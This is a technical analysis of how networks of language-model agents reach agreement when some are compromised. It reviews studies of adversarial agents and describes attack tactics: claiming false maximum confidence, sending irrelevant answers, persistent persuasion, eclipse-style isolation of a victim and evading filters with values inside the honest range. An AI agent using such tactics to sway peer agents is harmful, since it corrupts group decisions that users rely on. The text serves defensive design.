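For a group of seven or nine language models, like those of Lee and colleagues, exact testing takes almost no computation, so there is no reason to rely on a threshold formula. The computation added by links may matter more. In their procedure, adding links does not change the number of calls to the models, but each extra neighbour gives a model more text to read and score.

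For thousands of agents, the growth rule takes the least work if the designer controls how agents join. If the network already exists, the eigenvalue bound is the natural first test. A low result doesn't settle whether the network is robust enough, but the designer can add links, which never reduces robustness, and test again.

Links may also disappear after the test. If each agent loses at most j neighbours, robustness falls by at most j, because an agent that had k neighbours outside its group still has at least k−j. A network certified as 5-robust is therefore still 3-robust after every agent loses any two neighbours. A designer who expects such losses can certify a higher k from the start.

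## Experiments with language-model agents

The guarantees for k-robust networks assume that every honest agent applies a fixed formula in every round. A language model does not do this unless someone builds the formula in. It reads its neighbours' messages and writes a reply, which may be an average, a copy of the most persuasive message or something no neighbour suggested.

### Agreement without a filter

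In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Every agent saw every other agent's number and a short justification, and after each round the agents voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, provided that an honest agent had started with it.

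Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although no agent was compromised. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. In most failed runs, the group ran out of time.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four compromised agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs per setting. The compromised agents could send any number and any justification, but each had to send the same message to everyone, so they were malicious and not Byzantine. A single compromised agent made the success rate collapse. Again, the groups mostly stalled and rarely settled on a bad number. Trimmed averaging on the same complete networks would bring eight honest agents to agreement despite four malicious ones.

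The voting rule may explain some of the stalling. With four compromised agents, the eight honest ones make up exactly two-thirds of the group. If the compromised agents refuse to vote to stop, every honest agent must vote to stop in the same round. Some groups that ran out of time may therefore have held a common number without ending the game.

Anand and Pappas removed the vote and ran each game for a fixed number of rounds. They used 15 honest agents running the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a complete network. Each agent saw only the previous round's numbers, and the group succeeded if all honest agents held the same whole number at the end. In theory, a suitable rule could bring these agents to agreement despite as many as seven Byzantine agents. In batches of ten trials with no compromised agents, the honest agents agreed six to nine times. With six compromised agents, they never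 agreed in 30 trials. Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 30 did not help.

These failures don't contradict the theorems, which guarantee that some rule would work. Anand and Pappas asked the models to move toward the bulk of the other proposals, and a model that follows this instruction loosely is not applying such a rule.

### A filter in ordinary code

In a second set of trials with B compromised agents, Anand and Pappas used a program to filter out the B highest and B lowest numbers before passing the rest to each honest model. In 30 trials for each value of B, agreement rose to about 100% and stayed there when B went above seven.

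Anand and Pappas attribute the success above seven to a weak adversary. Their compromised agents did not know about the filter and pushed toward the ends of the range, where it removes numbers automatically. But the limit of seven applies to Byzantine agents, which can send different numbers to different neighbors, and these agents broadcast one number to everyone. Against agents limited to broadcasting, called malicious agents, trimmed averaging on a complete network with 15 honest members tolerates up to 14. The theory therefore predicted that a filter could work above seven, even against a cleverer attacker.

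The filter probably also helps by making the task easier. On a complete network, all honest agents receive nearly the same list, so trimming leaves them with nearly the same few numbers. In one test with no compromised agents, Anand and Pappas set the filter to delete six numbers from each end. This left each agent with only two or three of the others' numbers, and agreement rose from 60% to 100% over ten trials. The filter had no attackers' numbers to remove, so the improvement must have come from giving the agents fewer numbers to disagree about.

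An incomplete network is a better test of whether the pattern of links matters, because neighbours receive different lists. Anand and Pappas chose one such network and checked every division of its agents against Vaidya and colleagues' exact condition for Byzantine agents. The network meets the condition with up to four compromised agents and fails it with five. Agreement was frequent with four or fewer and less frequent with more. With four or fewer, the filter did at least as well as the unfiltered models but added little.

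Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a robustness condition on language models, and the result fits the theory. The evidence is weak, however, because more attackers would make agreement harder on any network. The unfiltered models also became less reliable beyond the limit, although the condition concerns agents that filter. Anand and Pappas suggest that the filter added little because the honest majority on this dense network was already robust. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which unfiltered models often failed on a complete network, the densest kind.

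### A filter that relies on the model's judgement

A program can't sort and trim answers in words, so Lee and colleagues have the models score them, in a procedure called Self-Anchored Consensus:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. It works through the problem again and scores each answer it has received. It ignores any confidence that the sender claims.
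4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer. The prompt asks it to favour high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for six rounds. Seven agents need 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

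In the main experiments, four of the seven agents used a strong model and two used a weaker one. The seventh was an adversary that sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question. Lee and colleagues set F = 3 to cover the adversary and both weak agents. They compared three kinds of 4-robust network: the fewest-link design of Lee and Panagou, the complete network, and Erdős–Rényi graphs that had passed an exact test. The table shows the percentage of questions that the strong agents answered correctly before and after the exchange:

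| Questions and strong model | Fewest links | Complete | Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 77 → 80 | 81 → 78 | 81 → 77 |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83 → 78 | 83 → 82 | 84 → 78 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68 → 71 | 68 → 72 | 68 → 71 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 → 68 | 74 → 67 | 75 → 70 |

The strong agents mostly kept their accuracy, with the largest losses on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The weak agents often became more accurate, rising on MATH-500, for example, from 42–44% to 55–60%. The main results don't include a majority vote on the initial answers, so it is unclear how much of the group's final accuracy required the agents to communicate.

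The answers did not always settle, either. On the commonsense questions, GPT-5 agents on the complete network started at 83% and then scored 67%, 80%, 73%, 77%, 70% and 83% over six rounds. In the first four rounds, the weaker agents' scores moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that strong and weak agents were partly swapping answers. If Lee and colleagues had stopped one round earlier, they would have recorded a loss of 13 points instead of almost none. Resilient consensus requires differences between agents to shrink over time, and these scores show little sign of that.

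Results were similar across the three kinds of network, which Lee and colleagues consider consistent with their theory that (F+1)-robustness matters more than how the network is built. But 4-robust networks of seven agents are all nearly complete, so the three kinds barely differed. Tests with nine agents allowed sparser graphs, and the honest majority answered 26 or 27 of 30 problems correctly on every network. Every network in both sets of tests was (F+1)-robust, so the experiments can't show whether the procedure needs that condition.

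### Does (F+1)-robustness keep honest agents connected?

Lee and colleagues support the condition with two properties. First, any answer that survives an agent's filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Second, after every agent has ignored up to F neighbours, the remaining links still contain a tree that leads from one agent to all the others. They conclude that the reliable agents remain connected to one another after filtering.

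That conclusion doesn't follow, because the tree may pass through compromised agents. Suppose a complete network has four honest agents and three compromised ones, with F = 3, and each honest agent rates its own answer 0.8, the other honest answers 0.7 and the compromised answers 0.9. Each honest agent then discards the three lowest-rated answers below its own, which are the other honest ones, and keeps the three compromised ones, so no honest agent hears from another.

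Both properties still hold in this example. Every surviving answer scores 0.9, above the lowest honest score of 0.7. The surviving links also contain a tree over all seven agents, but its root is a compromised agent.

This outcome requires the honest agents to disagree or to score inconsistently, since an agent that scores consistently would give a neighbour's identical answer the same score as its own. It also requires a false answer that looks better than the honest ones. Both conditions are most likely on hard questions, where a group has most to gain from discussion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may also give correct answers low scores and discard them.

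The claim about connections would hold under the stronger condition that the network is (2F+1)-robust, because the honest agents would then form an (F+1)-robust network on their own. Each could ignore F honest neighbours, and the remaining links would still contain a tree made up entirely of honest agents. For F = 3, the network would have to be 7-robust, which requires at least 13 agents.

Even this repair would give a weaker guarantee than trimmed averaging, where a false number that survives trimming can't pull an agent outside the honest range. When a false answer survives scoring, the agent has only rated it as highly as some honest answer. A right answer and a wrong one can get the same score, so limiting scores doesn't limit error.

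The experiments did not produce this failure, but they barely tested for it, because the adversaries answered unrelated questions and such answers are easy to recognise as wrong. With three of these adversaries and four honest GPT-4o mini agents, the honest majority still answered between 83% and 93% of 30 problems correctly. Lee and colleagues also tested four agents running a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, alongside three adversaries on problems from HMMT, another mathematics contest. The four agents solved every problem alone but only 93% after the exchange, so even these adversaries did some harm.

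### Six compromised agents in seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger tolerance, with success when six of seven agents were "malicious". The classical limit for a group of seven is two Byzantine agents.

The six "malicious" agents ran a weaker model than the seventh, such as GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o mini, but otherwise followed the procedure, so they were not attackers. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task that strong models tended to get right and weak models tended to get wrong. Even so, in one test on school mathematics, the seven agents on a complete network averaged 70% before any exchange. If the strong agent was always right, the other six were right about 65% of the time.

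In Zheng and colleagues' method, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters are most confident on average. In one version, the agents state their own confidence, while in the other, a small classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong estimates it from the model's internal activity.

In the classifier version, accuracy began at one in seven, as if only the strong agent was right. It rose to 100% on a complete network, three in seven on a chain, and two in seven on a star with a weak agent at the centre. We would expect these shares if the strong agent's immediate neighbours copied it and nobody else did. Such copying is useful for spreading an expert's answer among cooperative agents, but it does not show that the group can withstand attackers, who would have no reason to adopt a better answer.

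The method had seemed to tolerate six bad agents in seven, but Lee and colleagues also tested it against a single agent that did lie, by claiming a confidence of 1.0 for its irrelevant answers. With that agent present, the strong agents' accuracy on AIME fell from 78% to 0% on the complete network, from 76% to 0% on Erdős–Rényi graphs, and from 74% to 18% on the network with the fewest links. An agent that always claims maximum confidence wins every comparison, and a complete network links it directly to every other agent.

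### Do language models average?

If language models already behaved roughly like averaging agents, theorems about averaging might roughly apply to them. The evidence on whether they behave this way differs between how quickly they agree and what they agree on.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, none of them compromised, discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Most networks were Erdős–Rényi graphs with link probabilities above the connectedness threshold of (ln 20)/20, or about 0.15. The prompts set the weight each agent was to give its own view, usually 60% or 80%, and a separate model converted each message into a score between 0 and 1.

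The agents usually came close to agreement. In theory, averaging halves disagreement every ln 2/(−ln|λ|) rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. For λ = 0.9, that is about 6.6 rounds. The measured times followed this formula closely, so the pattern of links did affect how quickly the agents converged.

But the agents did not converge on the value that averaging predicts. The prediction was typically off by 0.32 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yazici and colleagues also used the averaging formula to predict whether a group would end up for, neutral or against, and it was right 32% of the time, no better than chance. Groups that began strongly in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, while on veganism the models leaned in favour.

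*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pull in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on several kinds of random graph. Adding a term that draws every agent toward an opinion specific to the model and topic reduced the formulas' error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. In a group of copies of one model, this pull acts on every honest agent in the same direction, and trimming doesn't remove it.

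Other researchers report a much better fit. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent repeatedly averages its neighbours' views with its own initial belief. They tested six language models in groups of four to eight agents on star and complete networks. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs over ten rounds. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also reports a good fit for groups of five DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5 agents, but not for Mistral Large.

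High figures like these are easier to reach when beliefs stop changing early, because a formula that predicts no change is then nearly right. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) avoided this problem by predicting the change in each round. They ran 90 discussions of medical cases, each among three agents in a ring. On discussions not used for fitting, the Friedkin–Johnsen model explained only 4% to 12% of the changes.

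Pokharel and Dantu also found that an agent's confidence in the correct diagnosis could rise above any agent's starting level. Averaging can't produce this, and trimmed averaging is designed to prevent it. But a user may want this to happen when a group is trying to solve a problem. A guarantee that the result stays within the range of the honest agents' starting values would rule out cases where discussion leads everyone to a better answer.

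The same freedom can lead a group away from the truth. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models, of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revised their confidence in a claim after hearing from one other agent. Across 73,080 measurements, 22% to 68% of a model's updates fell outside the range between the two opinions. When the two opinions were far apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's view. In groups of 12 real agents, the gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, which never happens under plain averaging.

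These results undermine the safety argument for trimmed averaging if a language model makes the final update. The proof that honest values stay in range requires each new value to lie between the agent's own value and those it keeps. A filter can control the model's input, but it can't stop the model from outputting a number outside that range. When agents exchange numbers, a simple remedy is to have the language model supply the starting value and ordinary code do the trimming and averaging. The theorems then apply exactly, but the agents no longer reason about each other's arguments.

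Dhayalkar argues that the choice of network hardly matters. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, algebraic connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. This is weak evidence against the theory, because under plain averaging with balanced weights, the final average equals the starting average on any connected network, so connectivity would explain none of the variation there either. Connectivity predicts how quickly opinions converge, and Yazici and colleagues found that it does so well.

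The simulations also included stubborn agents, whose opinions stayed at 0.95. When these made up 10% of the population, the share of Llama runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. Dhayalkar counted a run as reaching consensus if the standard deviation of opinions fell below 0.12. If that calculation included the stubborn agents, the standard deviation would be 0.135 even when everyone else agreed on 0.5. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be between the stubborn agents and everyone else.

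### Attackers and prompts

Abedini and colleagues tested how much one stubborn agent can sway a group of six language-model agents. They gave that agent a wrong answer and told it to defend the answer persistently. They considered only questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker. On average, 65% of the honest agents that were initially correct switched to a wrong answer when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, compared with 33% in a complete network and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star.

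Trimming would have changed these results. A complete network of six agents is 3-robust, so trimmed averaging tolerates one compromised agent. If all five honest agents had started with the same belief, the attacker could not have moved them. In a star, an agent at the edge has only the centre as a neighbour and would discard the centre's view whenever it differed from its own. This would protect the edge agent from an attacker at the centre, but would also prevent it from learning from an honest agent there.

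Models also react to what they are told about the network, which no theorem about k-robustness takes into account. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents with different models play a game in which each earns most if all four cooperate, but loses out if it cooperates and another does not. Before each round, every agent sent a one-word message. In one version, agents in a ring saw only their two neighbours' messages and were told that their view was restricted, and all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the agents had the same restriction but were not told about it, all four cooperated in every round.

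The comparison is imperfect because the version that didn't mention compromised agents also left out the number of players. But Berdoz and colleagues found a similar effect in games with no compromised agents. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded 59% of the time when the prompt mentioned that such agents might exist, and 75% when it did not. Warning agents about attackers may therefore make them more careful and less able to agree.

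### A sharper test

None of the experiments with compromised agents used more than a few dozen real models, far fewer than the number at which threshold formulas become useful. The attackers were also simple. They pushed toward extremes, sent irrelevant answers or repeated a false one, and none adapted its attack to a known filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade their filter by proposing numbers within the honest range. The tasks involved single numbers, opinions on one topic or short answers, whereas working agents often exchange plans, code and long arguments.

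A small experiment could still test the central idea more directly by comparing two networks of ten agents. One is the two-team network, in which each agent is linked to its four teammates and one counterpart on the other team. In the other, each agent is linked to all five members of the other team and none of its own. Both networks have 25 links and five neighbours per agent, but the first is only 1-robust and the second is 3-robust. With F = 1, trimmed averaging can therefore stall on the first but must succeed on the second. If language models with a filter showed the same difference, it could not be due to the number of agents, links or attackers.

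## Networks whose connections are chosen

The threshold formulas describe links that form by chance, but people and agents usually choose whom to contact. If two companies with 50 agents each connect in the two-team pattern, every agent is linked to all its colleagues and to one counterpart in the other company. The network has 2,500 of the 4,950 possible links, a density of about 0.505, and each agent has about 50 neighbours on average. The Erdős–Rényi formula for that density gives k of about 31, and so F = 15, but the network's true robustness is k = 1, which gives F = 0.

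Counting neighbours wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every agent here has 50 neighbours, more than the 38 or so that the least-connected agent typically has in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size and density. The formula is also being used outside its proven range, since the theorem keeps k constant as n grows. But a better formula based on density alone wouldn't fix the mistake, because a random network can have the same density as this one.

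The placement of links can matter far more than their number. If the companies give every agent a second counterpart, they add 50 links, but the network is still not 3-robust because no agent has three contacts in the other company. Three extra links are enough if one agent in the second company gets two more contacts in the first and one of its colleagues gets one more. The first company's agents form a 25-robust network, and the growth rule can add the second company's agents to it one at a time. The first to join has three links to the first company. The second has two links to the first company and one to the colleague who has already joined. The third has one link to the first company and two to colleagues, and everyone after that has at least three colleagues already in the network. The network is therefore 3-robust, which gives F = 1. The same method needs ten extra links for F = 2.

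### Coordinators and their sub-agents

Designers of AI systems often put one agent in charge. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, reports that centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025, although the evidence comes from case studies of a single software platform. Weber also found that the coding agents of four major providers share one design, in which a main agent works in a loop and hands subtasks to sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among systems where agents can create sub-agents. It says production systems typically combine two or three shapes.

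According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), central control simplifies delegating work, retrying failed steps and combining results, while groups of peer agents are harder to audit.

The simplest form of this design is a star. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tests a version in which specialists exchange messages only with the coordinator. If sub-agents have sub-agents of their own, the network is a tree. Every star or tree is exactly 1-robust, however many agents it has. It is at least 1-robust because it is connected, but it is not 2-robust because an agent at the end of a branch has only one neighbour, and 2-robustness requires every agent to have at least two. A chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, is 1-robust for the same reason.

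None of these shapes guarantees agreement under trimmed averaging with even one compromised agent. A better rule wouldn't solve the problem, because even agents that know the whole network need it to be 3-connected to tolerate one Byzantine agent, and removing a star's coordinator leaves no links.

A star can still be safe for some purposes, because its sub-agents may not need to agree with one another. Suppose an honest coordinator asks seven sub-agents for a number and takes the median. Even if three of the sub-agents are compromised, the median stays within the range of the honest answers. The danger is a compromised coordinator, which *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes as a "critical single point of failure". The designer of a star therefore needs evidence that the coordinator is secure, which k-robustness doesn't provide.

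In a star network, the agents' accuracy can depend heavily on which model is at the centre. Zheng and colleagues tested seven agents, one using a stronger model and six using weaker ones. On ten questions about which requests a model should refuse, the agents' average final accuracy was 94% with the stronger model at the centre and 34% with a weaker one there.

Designers may also remove links to save money or time. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that removes redundant links, keeps the network connected and speeds up agreement, but offers no protection against attack. A pruning method that preserves only connectivity can leave a tree, which has 99 links for 100 agents. The growth rule gives a 3-robust network of the same size with 295 links, 6% of all possible links. A designer who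 wants F = 1 can therefore prune heavily, as long as the network stays 3-robust.

A network that permits every link can also be sparse in practice if its agents use only a few links. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* includes a mesh in which any agent may delegate work to any other. The permitted links form a complete network, but each agent chooses which ones to use. Trimmed averaging needs an agent to hear from all its neighbours, so a certificate for the permitted links gives little assurance about agents that consult only one or two preferred neighbours.

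### Networks that agents have formed

Researchers have mapped several networks in which AI agents choose their own contacts. None of the studies below measured k-robustness, but some report enough data to calculate it or put an upper limit on it.

Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, studied 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a system Calin developed for communication between agents. Two agents can exchange messages only after both agree to trust each other. In February 2026, the network had 1,567 trust links, and each agent had about five on average. The network was split into 104 separate pieces, so it was not even 1-robust. The largest piece contained 66% of the agents, and 66 agents had no links to any other agent.

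An Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links would probably be disconnected too, because its average degree would be below the connectivity threshold of about 6.4. But its largest piece would contain about 99% of the agents, and only about four agents would be isolated. The real network was far more clustered, with two neighbours of the same agent 47 times as likely to be linked as in the random graph. Agents also tended to trust others that had registered at about the same time.

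Calin presents these links as the agents' own decisions, but installation scripts may have created some of them. Nearly two-thirds of the agents had a trust link with themselves, which serves no purpose for communication, and Calin suggests that automated setup could explain this.

The largest public examples come from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) mapped who replied to whom in the site's first three and a half days. The 5,981 agents averaged about 21 neighbours each. An Erdős–Rényi graph of that density would probably be 6-robust by the formula, which is enough for F = 2. But some agents were outside the largest connected piece, which contained "over 97%" of the agents, so the whole network was not even 1-robust.

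Only about 20% of reply links ran in both directions. If an agent's sources are the agents it has replied to, the median agent had one source. In a k-robust network with one-way links, at most one agent can have fewer than k sources, because two such agents, each treated as a group of one, would fail the test. The reply network was therefore far from 2-robust. But agents may read many posts without replying, so the true network of influence could be denser.

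Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, analysed a larger Moltbook sample of 39,924 agents. With links treated as two-way, all but 46 agents formed one connected component. At least one agent in that component had only one neighbour, so the component was exactly 1-robust.

| Network | Average neighbours | k suggested by the formula | Actual k |
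|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams of 50 | 50 | 31 | 1 |
| Pilot Protocol, trust links | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Moltbook, replies in first days | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Moltbook, largest piece of later sample | 14 to 29 | 2 to 8 | 1 |

A single poorly connected agent makes k low, so these values don't show that every part of the network is weak. Sodano and colleagues also found a core of 343 agents, each with at least 102 links to other members. The core could be highly robust, or it could contain two groups with few links between them. Its algebraic connectivity would be quick to calculate and would give a guaranteed minimum for the core's robustness.

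The same study shows that Moltbook's connectivity depends heavily on its most active members. When Sodano and colleagues removed 20% of agents at random, nearly all the remaining agents stayed connected. When they instead removed the 1% that had commented on posts by the most other agents, the largest connected piece held only 75% of the original network, so about 24% of all agents were cut off from it. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, removing the 1% of nodes with the most neighbours would cut off almost none of the others.

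In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) compared the site with randomly rewired networks in which every agent kept the same number of links. About the same share of agents was in the largest connected piece, but Moltbook was more clustered and divided more clearly into communities, so unequal numbers of neighbours don't fully explain its structure. Clear communities suggest that a network may not be k-robust, because two groups with few contacts between them may both lack an agent with at least k neighbours outside its own group. They don't prove this, since a few agents in each community might have enough outside contacts.

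Chirper, another social network for AI agents, looks different. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that about 43% of its follow links were mutual, and that typical distances between agents were close to those in a random network with the same numbers of links per agent.

Zhang and colleagues' proof that preferential attachment produces k-robust networks requires every newcomer to form at least k links. The very unequal link counts in the Pilot Protocol and Moltbook networks might suggest preferential attachment, but these networks contain agents with one link or none. A site that started with a k-robust group could meet the proof's condition by requiring each newcomer to follow at least k existing members, as long as the links last and the agents use them.

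Links between agents may not last. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents with different personalities contact one another freely for at least 65 hours, and repeated the experiment ten times. Nearly all the agents were in contact in the first hours, but most pairs soon stopped talking. By the end of the measured period, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs had been in contact for at least seven hours in a row, which gave each agent an average of 3.2 such partners. The threshold for 3-robustness in an Erdős–Rényi graph of this size is an average of 6.6 neighbours per agent. A certificate from the first hour could therefore be out of date a few days later.

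The number of lasting partners also depended on the model. The main experiment used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Agents using Llama 4 Scout sustained 2.6 partners on average, while those using Gemini 3.8 Flash sustained 39 of a possible 49. Alisch and colleagues ran the Gemini version only once, however. Replacing the model could therefore change the network as much as redesigning it would.

In the main experiment, 23 pairs of agents formed sustained connections in at least four of the ten runs. About 12 pairs would be expected to do so if each agent had kept the same number of partners but chosen them at random. An attacker who could run copies of the agents beforehand might therefore learn which contacts to target.

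### Attackers who influence the links

On a social site, an agent's neighbours depend partly on which posts the site displays. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for Moltbook posts on which several agents had commented or voted at nearly the same time. These posts received about six times as many early interactions as similar posts and appeared about 3.4 times as often in the feeds the researchers recorded. Coordination may not have caused the extra attention, since a popular post can attract many agents at once, and the researchers had no confirmed cases of manipulation to check against. But the results suggest that attackers could reach more honest agents by coordinating the agents they already control, without compromising any new ones.

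Bitcoin is an older and clearer case. Its computers, called nodes, learn about transactions from one another. In *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2015), Heilman, Kendler and colleagues showed that an attacker with enough internet addresses could take over every connection to and from a chosen node. At the time, a node normally made eight outgoing connections, picked from tables of addresses it had heard about, and accepted up to 117 incoming ones. The attacker filled these tables with its own addresses and useless ones, waited for the node to restart, and occupied the incoming connections. The victim then saw only the attacker's version of Bitcoin's transaction record, so it could, for example, accept a payment that the rest of the network had rejected.

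Random choice gives little protection if an attacker controls the list. If the node picks eight addresses uniformly at random from the usable ones, an attacker who owns 10% of the usable addresses gets all eight picks about once in 100 million times, while one who owns 90% gets them all 43% of the time.

An eclipse attack can succeed on a highly robust network because the attackers concentrate on one node. That node then has more than F compromised neighbours, so the F-local assumption fails however many links there are elsewhere in the network.

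Bitcoin's developers soon adopted three of the paper's defences. Nodes stopped favouring recently seen addresses. The software gave each address a fixed, random-looking place in the tables, so announcing it repeatedly did not help an attacker. The tables became larger, so an attacker needed more addresses to fill them. These changes made the attack harder while leaving the network open to anyone.

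### Assigning links at random

If letting agents choose their links causes the problem, a designer can remove that choice. A natural design is a K-out graph, in which each agent picks K others at random, but compromised agents could ignore the rule and all pick the same victim.

A public lottery would prevent this. The agents first register their names. An agreed source then publishes an unpredictable random number, and a fixed formula turns that number and each agent's name into a list of K contacts. Anyone can recompute the lists and reject a link that isn't on them.

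Registration has to close before the number is published, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying names until one was assigned to the victim. With 10,000 agents and K = 6, that would take about 1,700 attempts on average.

Without a shared register, agents can use secure peer sampling, which is designed to give each agent a random selection of the others even when some members spread false or repeated information. For example, an agent can apply a secret random function to every name it hears and choose the K names with the smallest results. Repeating a name doesn't change its result, so an attacker gains nothing by sending the same few names many times. The method assumes that the agent eventually hears most of the honest names and that the attacker can't create large numbers of false identities.

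Random assignment can still put too many compromised agents next to the same honest one. Suppose 10,000 agents have K = 6, which is enough for F = 1 in the limit of large n, and ten agents chosen at random are compromised. There is about a 46% chance that some honest agent has at least two compromised neighbours, which violates the F-local assumption. With K = 10, which is enough for F = 2, the chance that some honest agent has three or more compromised neighbours is about 1%, but the average agent has about 20 neighbours instead of 12.

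The main drawback of random contacts is that they may know nothing useful about the task. A designer could let agents consult whomever they like while they work, but have them use only values received over assigned links in the trimmed averaging. The contacts they chose would then have no direct input into the agreement, although they could still influence what an agent believes before the averaging starts.

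### Replacing compromised neighbours

Agents could instead keep their freedom to choose but drop neighbours that misbehave. Gao and colleagues propose a method for this, called active secure neighbour selection:

1. Each agent sends its neighbours its current value and the values it received from its own sources in the previous round.
2. The neighbours recompute the sender's update. If the result differs from the value it sent, they identify it as compromised and tell the other agents.
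3. Honest agents cut their links to the compromised agent and look for replacements in a pool of permitted contacts.
4. One honest agent serves as a reference point. Every other honest agent receives a score calculated from the links in the pool and takes at least one source with a lower score than its own. Following these links back from any honest agent always leads to the reference agent, so the honest agents stay connected.

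The method needs less robustness because it removes compromised agents instead of trimming their values. The pool must be (F+1)-robust, whereas the usual trimmed-averaging guarantee requires (2F+1)-robustness. With F = 2, the pool must be 3-robust instead of 5-robust. Each honest agent can lose up to F contacts from such a pool and the remaining honest agents will still be connected. Each agent needs only one source, so the agents don't have to use all the permitted links.

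Gao and colleagues simulated ten agents with a 3-robust pool. Two were compromised first, and a third later. Cutting off the third separated two honest agents from the others, but the method gave them new neighbours and the honest agents reached agreement.

The pool could be assigned at random. Sood and colleagues studied a K-out graph from which a randomly chosen share α of the agents is removed. In a large network, the remaining agents almost certainly stay connected if K exceeds ln n/(1 − α − ln α) by a fixed factor. For 10,000 agents with 10% removed, this threshold is about 2.9. The result covers random removals, but an attacker that chose its targets could do more damage.

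The method's main weakness is detection, because it assumes that honest agents receive accurate reports about who is compromised. A compromised agent might falsely accuse honest ones, or invent source values that make its own update look correct. A neighbour can catch invented values only if it has another way to learn what those sources really sent. The method also assumes that no agent is compromised at the start and that at most F neighbours of each agent ever are. The scores in step 4 require information about the whole pool, whereas trimmed averaging needs only what an agent's neighbours send.

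Checking an agent by recomputing its update is harder still for language models, because two honest copies of the same model can give different answers to the same messages. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that an agent is compromised. The check works if ordinary code computes the updates, but a compromised agent that only misstates its starting value would pass and keep its neighbours.

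## Whether the number of compromised agents stays fixed

The theorems take F as given, so a designer has to justify it separately. For example, an Erdős–Rényi network of 10,000 agents with an average of 22 neighbours is 3-robust about 99.9% of the time. With F = 1, 3-robustness guarantees agreement only while no honest agent has more than one compromised neighbour.

### Random and chosen targets

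Suppose ten of the 10,000 agents are compromised at random. Each honest agent is linked to any given one of them with probability 0.0022. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the probability that an honest agent is linked to at least two of them is about 45 × 0.0022², or 0.0002. On average, about two of the 9,990 honest agents will have two or more compromised neighbours, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Compromising a thousandth of the network is therefore usually enough to break the 1-local assumption.

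Two compromised neighbours can move an honest agent's value to any number they choose. If both report 1,000, the agent discards one of these values and averages the other with its own. It then passes on a false value, even though it has followed the rule.

The damage can spread, because any agent with two neighbours far above the honest range is also at risk. If s agents hold such values, about 0.024s² others have links to at least two of them. By this rough calculation, the damage tends to die out if fewer than about ten agents are compromised at the start. If more are compromised and they report extreme enough values, the damage tends to reach almost the whole network. With 20, the first wave affects about nine honest agents, and later waves are larger.

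An attacker who chooses targets can exceed the limit of F by compromising F+1 neighbours of the same honest agent, which is only two agents when F = 1. Against such an attacker, a threshold for fixed F therefore covers only F compromised agents in total, however large the network is. For F = 1, that is 1% of 100 agents but 0.01% of 10,000.

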